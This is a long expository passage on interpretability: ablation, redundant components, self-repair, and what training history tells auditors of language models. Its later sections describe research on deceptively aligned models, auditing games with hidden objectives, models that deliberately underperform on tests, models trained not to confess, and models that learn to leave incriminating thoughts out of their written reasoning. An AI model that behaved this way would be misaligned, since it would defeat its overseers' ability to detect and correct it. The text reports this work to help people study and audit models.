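When either of two parts can produce an output without the other, philosophers call the output overdetermined. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, points out that interpretability research usually treats a cause as something without which the effect would not have happened. By that standard, neither part causes the output, so removing one part at a time systematically misses redundant parts.

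Mueller also describes how a part can influence a later part without affecting the output. For example, a hiker ducks because a boulder is rolling towards him, and ducking saves his life, but he would also have survived without the boulder. An earlier analysis of a small Pythia model had found a feature that helps continue numbered lists, but nothing that fed into it. Mueller found detectors for numbers and number sequences by measuring effects on that feature instead of on the model's output.

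GPT-2 Small contains a well-known case of redundancy. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads copy the right name to the output, and eight others can act as backups. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026), removing the three main heads changed the model's preference for the right name, originally 2.57, by only 0.28. Removing the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual removals.

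Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant part in the intact network. The two can have the same activations, the same gradients and the same single-ablation effects. Their method therefore removes the main heads first and scores every other head by how much its importance grows:

score = damage from removing the head after the main heads are gone − damage from removing it in the intact network

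This score separated the known backups from other heads with a value of 0.941, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best method that examined only the intact network reached 0.665. When the researchers instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the value fell to about 0.40, so the backups respond to the loss of the main heads in particular. Computing the score requires knowing the main heads in advance, and someone searching a model for unknown redundancy would not know them.

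### Self-repair in language models

Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found it in a seven-billion-parameter model completing factual statements. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on a different prompt and measured how the later layers changed. In the middle of the network, these changes restored about 70% of the support that the predicted word had lost.

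This model was trained without dropout, a suspected cause of redundancy because it randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so encourages spare capacity. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that gradient descent itself may occasionally break components, in which case redundancy would help during training but not afterward. They could not test this because their experiments used a finished model.

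In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single attention heads from models in several families, using ordinary text, and found self-repair, meaning that the rest of the model compensated for the loss. For example, if a head adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next token but removing it lowers that score by only 0.2, self-repair accounts for the other 0.3. The amount varied greatly from one token to the next, and sometimes the model overcorrected.

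Perhaps 30% of the compensation for a removed head came from layer normalisation. Removing a head tends to shrink the activations, so the normalisation divides by a smaller number and amplifies everything that remains. This doesn't require any other part to take over the head's job. Some later neurons also partly cancel what a head contributes. If a head adds 1 and a neuron responding to it subtracts 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the net loss is only 0.3.

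Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that cancellation of this kind explains self-repair in general. They studied four models that judged whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers changed the signal in these neurons by degrees and measured the contribution of later parts:

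contribution = fixed amount + γ × strength of the signal

A negative γ marks a counterweight, a part that opposes the signal, and does so less as the signal weakens. Of 81 later parts, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Straight lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the contributions at strengths in between, whereas a backup that switched on only after a failure would produce a bend in the curve. The counterweights were therefore already active in the intact model.

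This evidence comes mainly from one task, measured at a single token. In GPT-2's name-copying circuit, seven of the ten heads that the researchers could test also behaved as counterweights, which fits poorly with the idea that they are dormant backups. The distinction changes the expected result of a joint ablation. A true backup holds a spare copy of an ability, so removing it along with the main part does much more damage than removing the main part alone. In the simple example of cancellation, removing the neuron along with the head does no more damage than removing the head alone.

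### Eight heads that matter together

Redundancy can also change during training. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) tracked it across 154 checkpoints of the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, using a task where the model had to supply the right closing bracket in nested sequences. They measured the gap between the model's scores for the correct bracket and one fixed wrong bracket, and how far this gap fell when they zeroed the eight attention heads in the first layer.

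| Training step | Drop from removing all eight heads | Sum of the eight single drops | Same sum, ignoring signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.15 | −0.27 | 0.39 |
| 8,000 | 1.38 | −0.08 | 0.57 |
| 32,000 | 2.80 | 0.08 | 0.46 |
| 64,000 | 2.79 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| 143,000 (end) | 1.56 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

At step 32,000, the heads together accounted for most of the model's margin of 3.55, but their individual effects added up to only 0.078. Cancellation between positive and negative effects explains little of this gap, because the sum is still only 0.46 when signs are ignored. By the end of training, the individual effects added up to nearly the joint effect. The margin had barely changed, at 3.54, so the model performed about equally well at both points but distributed the computation differently.

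Part of the joint damage may come from setting the heads' outputs to zero rather than from losing information specific to the input. In another set of measurements on the finished model, zeroing all eight heads lowered the margin by 1.78, while replacing each output with its average for that position lowered it by 0.14. On brackets in natural text, zeroing lowered the margin by 2.28 and averaging lowered it by 1.69, so there the heads supplied information specific to the input.

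Each head's Fisher information, the sensitivity measure from the blurred-image experiments, did not reveal the redundancy either. From one checkpoint to the next, changes in the eight heads' combined Fisher information had a correlation of 0.71 with changes in the sum of their single-ablation effects when Ji and colleagues measured damage to the whole output distribution. The correlation with changes in the heads' joint effect on the margin was 0.03.

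### Early features that stay in use

Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, examined whether features that persist from early training matter more than others. They trained a sparse autoencoder for each of four layers at seven checkpoints of two Pythia models. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They matched features across checkpoints when the features responded to similar tokens.

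In the 160-million-parameter model, 51 features persisted through at least four of the six checkpoints after the start. Of these, 37 were already present at step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training. The researchers then removed the features from all four layers at once. The table gives the rise in loss, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Features removed together | 160 million parameters | 410 million parameters |
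|---|---|---|
| Persistent features | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Similarly broad features with a less stable history | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Narrow features | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

A rise of 0.90 in loss multiplies perplexity by about 2.5. When the researchers removed features one at a time, the damage from removing broad and narrow features was statistically indistinguishable. The difference appeared only when they removed features together.

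Stecher and colleagues call the persistent features a "carrier scaffold", but the finished model still relies on them. They are working or replaceable parts by the removal test, not something that training could discard. Nobody prevented them from forming, so we don't know whether the model needed them to learn.

The effect of persistence is also uncertain. In the smaller model, the intervals for persistent and less persistent features overlap widely. They don't overlap in the larger model, but removing the narrow features did more damage there than removing the less persistent broad ones, which is hard to explain if broad features form the model's framework. The researchers also chose the less persistent features for their less stable history, so the comparison is not strictly between early and late features.

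Nearly all the damage in the smaller model came from removing 19 features that were hard to interpret, many of which respond to broken characters or fragments of characters. Removing these caused damage of 0.91, while removing the other 32, which respond to things like word endings and connectives, caused almost none. The early features still responded to much the same tokens as at step 1,000, but the directions in which they affected the activations had changed. Restoring the directions from step 1,000 caused damage of 0.96, about as much as removing the features.

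All these results depend on the autoencoders, which failed in the last layer of the smaller model. The number of active features there fell from 612 at step 80,000 to 39 at step 120,000, and none counted as persistent. Replacing that layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction did more damage than replacing them with their average. Training the autoencoder on ten times as much data didn't restore the features. Stecher and colleagues attribute the failure to a change in the layer's activations, so the layer may still have had lasting structure.

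### When ablation overstates a part's role

Ablation can also make a part look more important than it is. Even if the part contributed little, the value that replaces its output can disrupt the rest of the network. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes deletion, which removes information about the input, from spoofing, which inserts misleading information. Setting a head to zero may produce a combination of activations that never occurred in training, and later layers may then behave unpredictably.

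To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson search for the constant output that does the least damage:

replacement = the constant a that gives the lowest average loss when the part always outputs a

This constant carries no more information about the input than zero does, so any extra damage from zeroing must come from spoofing. For the median component in GPT-2 Small's name-copying task, using the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zeroing, 33.0% as much as using the component's average output, and 17.7% as much as using its output on a random other input. So most of the damage that ordinary ablations attributed to a typical component on this task did not come from losing its information.

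On Ahmad and colleagues' scale of signal strength, 1 is the neuron's ordinary value and −1 is its value on the matching statement with the opposite truth value. Suppose a neuron averages 4 on true statements and 2 on false ones. The neutral value is then 3, and an activation of zero is −3 on the scale. Zeroing the neuron on a true statement therefore pushes the signal well past what a false statement would produce, rather than just hiding that the statement is true.

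No standard replacement for a removed part's output always does the least damage. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that zero is not a special value for a component, and repeats its main tests with average values. But *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) reports that in image classifiers, averages did significantly more damage than zero. Zeroing can also make a useful part look harmful. Rushing and Nanda found that zeroing an attention head that supported the correct token could raise that token's score, because normalisation amplified the other contributions.

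A finished network sometimes depends on a part that a slightly different network could do without, as GPT-2 does on layer normalisation. Chen and colleagues warn that ablation can make a part look essential only because it is entangled with others. Trying several replacement values helps detect spoofing, but only further training can show whether the network could adapt to losing the part.

### The cases side by side

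The next table compares the main cases by the prevention and removal tests, counting any later withdrawal of an aid as removal.

| What was temporary | Effect of prevention | Effect of removal | Another route? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary positional embeddings | Perplexity 23.77 instead of 21.72 | Almost none after retraining (21.73) | Yes, other positional signals |
| Orthogonalised memory read | 3 of 16 runs succeeded instead of 9 | Little if faded out, usually 5 to 9 points if switched off | Yes, a different learning rate schedule |
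| Layer normalisation in GPT-2 | Loss 0.11 higher with a substitute, in a single comparison | Loss 0.014 to 0.067 higher after retraining | Yes, careful starting weights or scaling |
| Learned positional bonuses | Accuracy 9% instead of 77% | 73% if faded out, 10% if switched off at the end | None found |
| Early class-selective neurons | Lower accuracy while suppression continued | About none when suppression began after one epoch | Yes, the network recovered once suppression ended |
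| BERT's grammatical heads | Grammar score 0.67 instead of 0.74 | Not tested separately from learning | Only partly, through use of longer context |
| In-context learning before the hybrid strategy | None for the hybrid strategy | It faded by itself | Yes |
| Strong induction heads before few-shot learning | Almost none when researchers weakened induction | Little in larger finished models | Yes |
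| Memorising before grokking | Often none, and faster generalisation | Removing the remnants lowered the loss | Yes |
| Half-trained teacher checkpoint | Student failed within the budget | None after switching to the final teacher | None found within the budget |
| Easy examples first | Usually none in training of normal length | Nothing to remove | Yes, random order |
| Written steps in nine-digit multiplication | Accuracy 0% instead of 99% | 99% after gradual withdrawal, though one of two runs failed | Yes, mixed problem lengths in related tests |
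| 80% of ResNet-50's weights | 72.1% with fixed random connections, 76.8% for the dense network | 75.6% after gradual pruning | Yes, changing the connections during training |
| First training on half the images | Accuracy rose from 51.7% to 56.2% | Nothing to remove | Yes, a fresh start |
| Early weight decay in ResNet-18 | Error about 7% instead of 5% | None when it stopped halfway | Late weight decay did not replace it |
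| Inoculation prompt | Unwanted persona in 31% of answers instead of at most 1% in most runs | Behaviour improved, but the persona returned with the prompt | Yes, steering or adapters |
| Persistent features in Pythia | Not tested | Loss 0.90 higher in the smaller model | Unknown |

The strongest cases are rotary embeddings, the orthogonalised read, the half-trained teacher and written steps. Each gave gradient descent a usable signal where it otherwise had little or none. Once the network had learned from that signal, it could often work without the source. Early weight decay and inoculation prompts work differently. A network can fit its training examples without them, but they change how well it generalises or which behaviours it carries into new situations.

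Memorising, in-context learning and the first round of training on half the images also came early, but when researchers prevented them, networks generally did as well or better.

Most rows list another way to get the same result, so few of these aids were strictly necessary. The removal column includes both aids that researchers could simply omit and aids that they could remove only gradually or with retraining. Several of the second kind would have looked essential if researchers had ablated them directly. For BERT's grammatical heads and Pythia's persistent features, one of the two tests is still missing, so neither can yet count as a scaffold.

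## What a finished model can and cannot tell an auditor

Only someone who can rerun the training can do a prevention test, and an auditor usually arrives after training has ended. How much this limits the audit depends on what the auditor wants to know. Suppose a bank plans to use a language model to answer its customers. A thousand sample conversations are good evidence of how the model now handles ordinary questions. They are weaker evidence of how it will behave in untested situations, such as when a customer mixes two languages, and weaker still of how it will change if the bank fine-tunes it on its own records.

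### Why the final weights might be enough

There is a strong argument that training history is irrelevant to present behaviour. A language model computes the probabilities of the next token from its weights and its input. The surrounding software then picks a token, and it may also add instructions or run other programs. Once all of these are fixed, so is the probability of every output:

P(output | weights, input, software, history) = P(output | weights, input, software)

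Two models with exactly the same weights would behave identically, even if only one had gone through a phase of in-context learning during training, because a structure that is no longer in the weights cannot affect behaviour. Mutlu's pairs of image classifiers are consistent with this, because the different orders of training left them with different weights.

The argument also applies to untested inputs and, with one exception, to further training. Earlier training affects later gradient descent only through the current weights, except that the optimiser may carry over running averages of earlier gradients.

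### What an auditor can afford to test

The weights may determine the model's behaviour on every input, but an auditor can try only a small fraction of them. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of 20 tokens. If a model misbehaves on one prompt in 10,000, a test of 1,000 random prompts has about a 90% chance (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) of missing the problem. After n random tests without a failure, the auditor can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n, and only for prompts like those tested. Examining the model's parts also has limits, because redundant parts may look unimportant until someone removes them together.

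History can therefore be useful evidence. A doctor asks about past illnesses for the same reason, although only the present state of the body can cause symptoms. Bayes' rule gives the size of the update:

odds afterward = odds before × P(evidence | trait) / P(evidence | no trait)

Suppose an auditor has tested a finished model and estimates a 20% probability (odds of 1 to 4) that it has a harmful trait with an unknown trigger. The auditor then learns that the developers fine-tuned the model on examples of that trait and used an inoculation prompt. If this history is four times as likely for a model with the hidden trait as for one without it, the probability rises to 50% (odds of 1 to 1). The weights haven't changed, but the auditor now has a good reason to search for the trigger.

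The result depends heavily on the ratio of 4, and an auditor would have few comparable models to estimate it from. With a ratio of 1.5, the probability rises only to 27%. The ratio must also measure what the history adds to the tests already done. If those tests had settled whether the trait was present, the ratio would be 1.

### The case for looking at training

In her essay for The Gradient, Saphra calls the habit of explaining a network from its final state alone "interpretability creationism". She compares it to how Europeans once explained the cuckoo, which lays its eggs in other birds' nests. For centuries, they saw the bird that raised the chick as a generous host, but Darwin's work on such birds suggested that the host was a victim. An explanation of part of a network can be just as appealing and still be wrong. The part may be vestigial, or it may have been a precondition for some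 later structure, a competitor of one, or a side effect that never had a function.

Saphra's example is a set of text classifiers that her co-authors had trained with different seeds. The finished networks fell into clusters that generalised differently. Some runs might have been trapped in a worse solution, or they might just have been slower to reach the better one. Earlier checkpoints showed that networks near the centre of a cluster became more firmly attached to it as training went on, although some others moved to the better cluster. Anyone hoping to fix such a classifier with more training would need to know whether it was trapped or just slow.

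Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, extend the criticism to AI research as a whole. They want researchers to be able to predict a model's properties before training ends, correct a run that is going wrong and, eventually, design training that reliably produces the properties they want. One of their examples of the more common approach, fixing problems after training, is DALL-E 2, an image generator that mostly drew white men when users asked for a CEO. OpenAI responded by adding words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts without telling them. The pictures became more varied, but the bias stayed in the model, where an auditor who tested only the complete product could have missed it.

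Biderman and colleagues answer four opposing views. Some researchers think engineering works well enough without a theory, but fixes found by trial and error don't reliably carry over to the next model. Others think networks are too complex for theory, though scaling laws already predict a model's loss from its size and computing budget. Still others think networks are too random, but genetics deals successfully with random processes. A newer view is that the research should be left to AI systems, whether or not people understand the results. Biderman and colleagues object that this would produce models faster while leaving their failures just as poorly understood.

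The view closest to an auditor's work is that developers should correct harmful behaviour after training, because safety can't wait for a theory of training. Biderman and colleagues accept that such corrections are often necessary, but blame them for recurring failures such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals. Their claim seems too strong, because nobody has yet shown that a science of training would prevent jailbreaks. Researchers can predict a model's loss much better than its particular behaviours. For example, they predicted what a model would memorise more accurately from its own partly trained checkpoints than from smaller finished models, which is a good reason to keep checkpoints. But the predictions weren't accurate enough to identify which sequences the finished model would memorise.

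### Stories about development can mislead too

An auditor with a series of checkpoints may also wrongly assume that whatever developed first helped produce what followed. In Singh and colleagues' networks, in-context learning came before the hybrid strategy, yet the hybrid strategy developed much as before when they prevented in-context learning. Saphra acknowledges that causal claims require interventions, and that some claims need no training history, such as the claim that a neuron responds to a certain property of the input.

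Even experimental results can be oversimplified. In the experiments described earlier, whether a penalty on selectivity helped or harmed depended on its strength and timing. In the Quanta Magazine interview *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), Saphra says more simply that image classifiers improve when researchers prevent highly selective neurons from developing.

Trott gives an example of how to test an explanation based on a model's training history. He and a colleague studied how Pythia models distinguish the meaning of "lamb" in "marinated lamb" from its meaning in "friendly lamb". In the smallest model, two attention heads began attending to the informative word at about the time the model began to separate the two meanings. The timing could have been a coincidence, so they ablated the heads at every checkpoint. This made no difference early in training, but later it did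 more damage than ablating random heads. The model evidently used the heads once it had the ability, though it may not have needed them to learn it.

### How much the path matters

The value of one run's history depends on how path-dependent training is. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) considers this for a model that behaves well in training only to protect some other goal. In training, such a model would be indistinguishable by its behaviour from one with the intended goal. Hubinger illustrates the general problem with a network that learns to separate blue shapes of one kind from red shapes of another. The training examples don't determine whether it should go by colour or by shape when the colours are swapped. According to Hubinger, such networks always go by colour, so something about training other than the examples must favour that rule.

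If path dependence is high, training runs on the same data can produce very different models, and Hubinger's argument depends on the order in which a model learns things. A model might learn exactly the intended goal before it understands the training process. Deception would then not improve its score, so gradient descent would not favor it. Hubinger thinks the opposite order is more likely for complex goals. A model that understands training but has only a rough version of the goal could reach a high score with little further change if the rough goal became a long-term one that the model could best serve by acting as if it had the intended goal.

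If path dependence is low, similar training runs reach much the same solution, so the outcome depends on which solution training favours. Hubinger argues that a deceptive model would be simpler to specify, because its goal could be almost anything, but slower to run, because it would have to work out what its developers want.

If training is highly path dependent, checkpoints from the run itself would be valuable, because they might show what the model learned first. If path dependence is low, an auditor could learn nearly as much from other runs with similar data and objectives. Hubinger leaned slightly toward low path dependence but thought the truth might lie in between. His evidence for high path dependence included copies of BERT that generalised very differently after fine-tuning on the same data. As evidence for low path dependence, he cited grokking, where networks arrive at the same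 exact rule after a long period of memorising their training data.

Later evidence is also mixed. Trott describes a comparison of Pythia models that had seen the same data in the same order but started from different weights. Their predictions became alike, diverged, and then slowly converged again, most clearly in the larger models. This suggests that the training path matters less for the average predictions of large models, but it is much weaker evidence about rare behaviour, which hardly affects an average. Hubinger's conclusions about deception are even more speculative because they rest on assumed stages of learning that nobody had observed.

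### Searching for a behaviour that someone has hidden

Auditing games provide direct evidence of what auditors can find. One group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, and other groups try to discover it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a 2025 game, three of four teams found that a model had a hidden objective related to reward hacking. In another game, auditors who could see only the models' outputs failed to identify which models were deliberately underperforming on tests. With only a few human teams, it is hard to separate the effect of a team's access to the model from the effect of its skill, and a team can't replay a game once it knows the answer.

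Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor. They trained 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from synthetic documents that described it. The researchers then trained every version not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. The agent investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any of them was right.

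| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A second AI model that wrote many texts for the audited model to continue | 58.0% |
| A second AI model that got the audited model to write users' messages | 53.2% |
| A second AI model that supplied the first words of the audited model's answers | 51.6% |
| A vector that steered the audited model toward honesty | 22.3% |

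The three most successful tools don't use the weights directly. Tools that read or changed activations raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. They made almost no difference on the corresponding models that learned from conversations, and they lowered success by 3 to 4 percentage points after the stronger training. An auditor with access to the weights therefore also needs tools that suit the model.

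Success rates depended heavily on how the behaviour was trained into the model. The average over all tools was 51.3% for the easiest training recipe and 22.2% for the hardest. Having the model continue texts worked 86.6% of the time on the easiest recipe. An auditor who knew which recipe the developers had used could choose tools accordingly, so training history can help even when the auditor can test only the finished model.

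Sometimes the finished model reveals part of that history. One behaviour was giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. The agent rarely found this by chatting with the model. But when the agent had the model write users' messages, some of these users mentioned working at Anthropic, as the users in its training data had. With this clue, the agent identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the two versions that were trained less strongly not to confess.

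### What fine-tuning leaves behind

The agent in those experiments had no copy of the model from before the hidden training. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, show how useful one can be. They ran the original and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text and calculated, for each of the first five tokens,

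trace = average of (activation in the fine-tuned model − activation in the original model)

They then translated the trace into likely words. They also added it to the fine-tuned model's activations to see what the model would write. For a model trained to express a love of cats, the likely words included "cat" and "kitty", although the web text had nothing to do with cats.

Across 33 fine-tuned models, an AI agent given this information and allowed five questions identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. The best agent without the information did so in 39%, even with 50 questions. Comparing the fine-tuned model with a version from before its training as a chat assistant worked about as well.

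These models were all trained on very uniform data, and the traces seem to be a form of overfitting to it. Adding one piece of unrelated text for every ten training examples weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of both, the agents' average grades were no higher than the grade for identifying the broad purpose. Ordinary chat training, which is much more varied, left little or no trace. A trace is therefore good evidence of narrow fine-tuning, but a model without one may still have had a lot of training that an auditor would want to know about.

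The cat-loving model is also an example of subliminal learning, which limits what an auditor can learn from training data. A teacher model is told to love cats and then writes sequences of numbers. A student model trained only on those numbers sometimes comes to prefer cats. An auditor reading the numbers would find nothing about animals, so it may matter more to know which model wrote them and with what instructions.

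Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect is fragile. LoRA is a cheap method of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them:

new weights = original weights + (α / r) × B × A

In LoRA, A and B are narrow matrices, α sets the size of the weight change, and the rank r limits how many independent directions that change can have. In one experiment, a Qwen model named the wolf as its favourite animal 8.9% of the time before it was trained on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves. After training, the figure was 9.1% at rank 4, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights instead of using LoRA.

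The result also depended on the instructions that accompanied the numbers. The 50.4% came from tests with Qwen's standard instruction, which was also used in training. Without that instruction, the rate was 12.9%. When the training instruction named ChatGPT instead, the student chose wolves up to 97.9% of the time when tested with that same instruction, but only about 1% of the time with Qwen's. An auditor who tested the model only with its standard instruction would have concluded that it tended to avoid wolves. The title's claim may be too general, though, because subliminal learning also occurs reliably in GPT-4.1 models, and OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

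### Relearning as a test

An auditor can train a copy of the model to test for loss of plasticity, and also to see whether unwanted behaviour comes back. Suppose developers have removed a harmful behaviour, and the auditor fine-tunes the copy on a few examples of it. If the behaviour returns after 20 steps (the numbers here are invented), while a similar model that never had it needs 200 to learn it, the removal probably left much of the underlying ability in place. The auditor needs the second model for comparison because some behaviours are easy for any model to learn.

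Fast learning doesn't prove that a model once had the behaviour, either. After Chen and colleagues briefly suppressed the formation of grammatical heads early in BERT's training, the heads formed sooner than usual, even though these models had never had them before.

Removed behaviour may also return after training that wasn't meant to restore it. Biderman and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning on harmless data weakened a model's safety training. For the bank in the earlier example, the most relevant test would be to fine-tune a copy of the model on data like the bank's and then repeat the safety tests. The auditor would need access to the weights or at least to a fine-tuning service, and the result would hold only for the kind of training tested.

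### Access in late 2026

Until recently, outside evaluators often received only the final checkpoint, shortly before release, although OpenAI has supported outside tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing the final checkpoint is insufficient. A model can do harm inside the company before its release, many risks depend on the company's procedures as well as on the model, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, would benefit from wider access for evaluators, but OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) independently supports at least the first point. It describes failures that appeared during internal use of a model and that the company's existing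 tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from those failures.

Developers can also monitor a model during training. Records from this monitoring can reveal behaviour that training later removes or hides, if someone keeps them and an auditor can see them. OpenAI reported in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) that it monitors every reinforcement learning run of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Outside testers had earlier found gaps in its monitoring.

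Outside evaluators have gained more access in stages. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating companies gave METR, an independent evaluator, access to their most capable internal models and those models' unedited reasoning, but decided which non-public information METR could disclose. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recounts that in September 2026 frontier companies committed to giving evaluators employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment. In October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff had such access. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto them.

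OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, lists four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that its team of six will spend four months at OpenAI, with access limited by agreed rules. The team will examine whether training rewards models for undermining their developers' control, whether such behaviour occurs in tests or internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. The question about training is the hardest to answer from a finished model, which may have learned the behaviour without showing it. Earlier joint work found that models can increasingly favour what a grader prefers over what users ask for as reinforcement learning progresses. An evaluator with only the last checkpoint could measure that preference but not how it changed during training.

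Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower assignment, a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests for models after pretraining. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the programme doesn't meet the promise but welcomes the choice of assessors and their planned work.

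### What more records would add, and what they would cost

Checkpoints would let an auditor see when a behaviour appeared, whether it faded, and which parts the model was using at the time. In the Quanta interview, Saphra says that companies rarely share them, even when they allow some access to a model's internals. Storage is unlikely to be the main obstacle. A 70-billion-parameter model takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so 154 checkpoints, the number Ji and colleagues used for Pythia, would need about 22 terabytes. Resuming training exactly from a checkpoint also requires the optimiser's state, which can be several times larger than the weights. Security is probably a greater concern, because each checkpoint is another model that someone could steal, and earlier ones may lack safety training.

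An auditor with access to the training data could search it for examples of a suspected trait and for the instructions that accompanied them, which would suggest triggers to test. Because of subliminal learning, the auditor would also need to know where any synthetic data came from. Developers may prefer to allow supervised searches on their own premises rather than hand over a copy, because the data are commercially valuable and may contain private or copyrighted material.

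Logs of settings and interventions take up little space. An auditor could use them to find out whether developers used a temporary penalty, changed the learning rate partway through or withdrew a training prompt, none of which the auditor could reliably infer from the weights. Knowing what reinforcement learning rewarded is especially useful. If the reward depended on a model's written reasoning, the model may have learned to leave out incriminating thoughts, and an auditor should trust that reasoning less. Training transcripts are much harder to use, because there are too many for people to read and automated monitors make mistakes.

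New training runs would make prevention tests possible. The computation for a run is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of training tokens, so a model with 1% of the weights and 1% of the data needs about one ten-thousandth of the computation. A hundred such runs, with different seeds and with a suspected influence present or absent, would use about 1% of the original computation. But small models may not behave like large ones. In one of Arefin and colleagues' comparisons, early weight decay helped a small model and slightly harmed a larger one. An auditor would need runs at several sizes to see whether an effect grows, shrinks or reverses, and even a steady trend might not continue up to the size of the model under audit.
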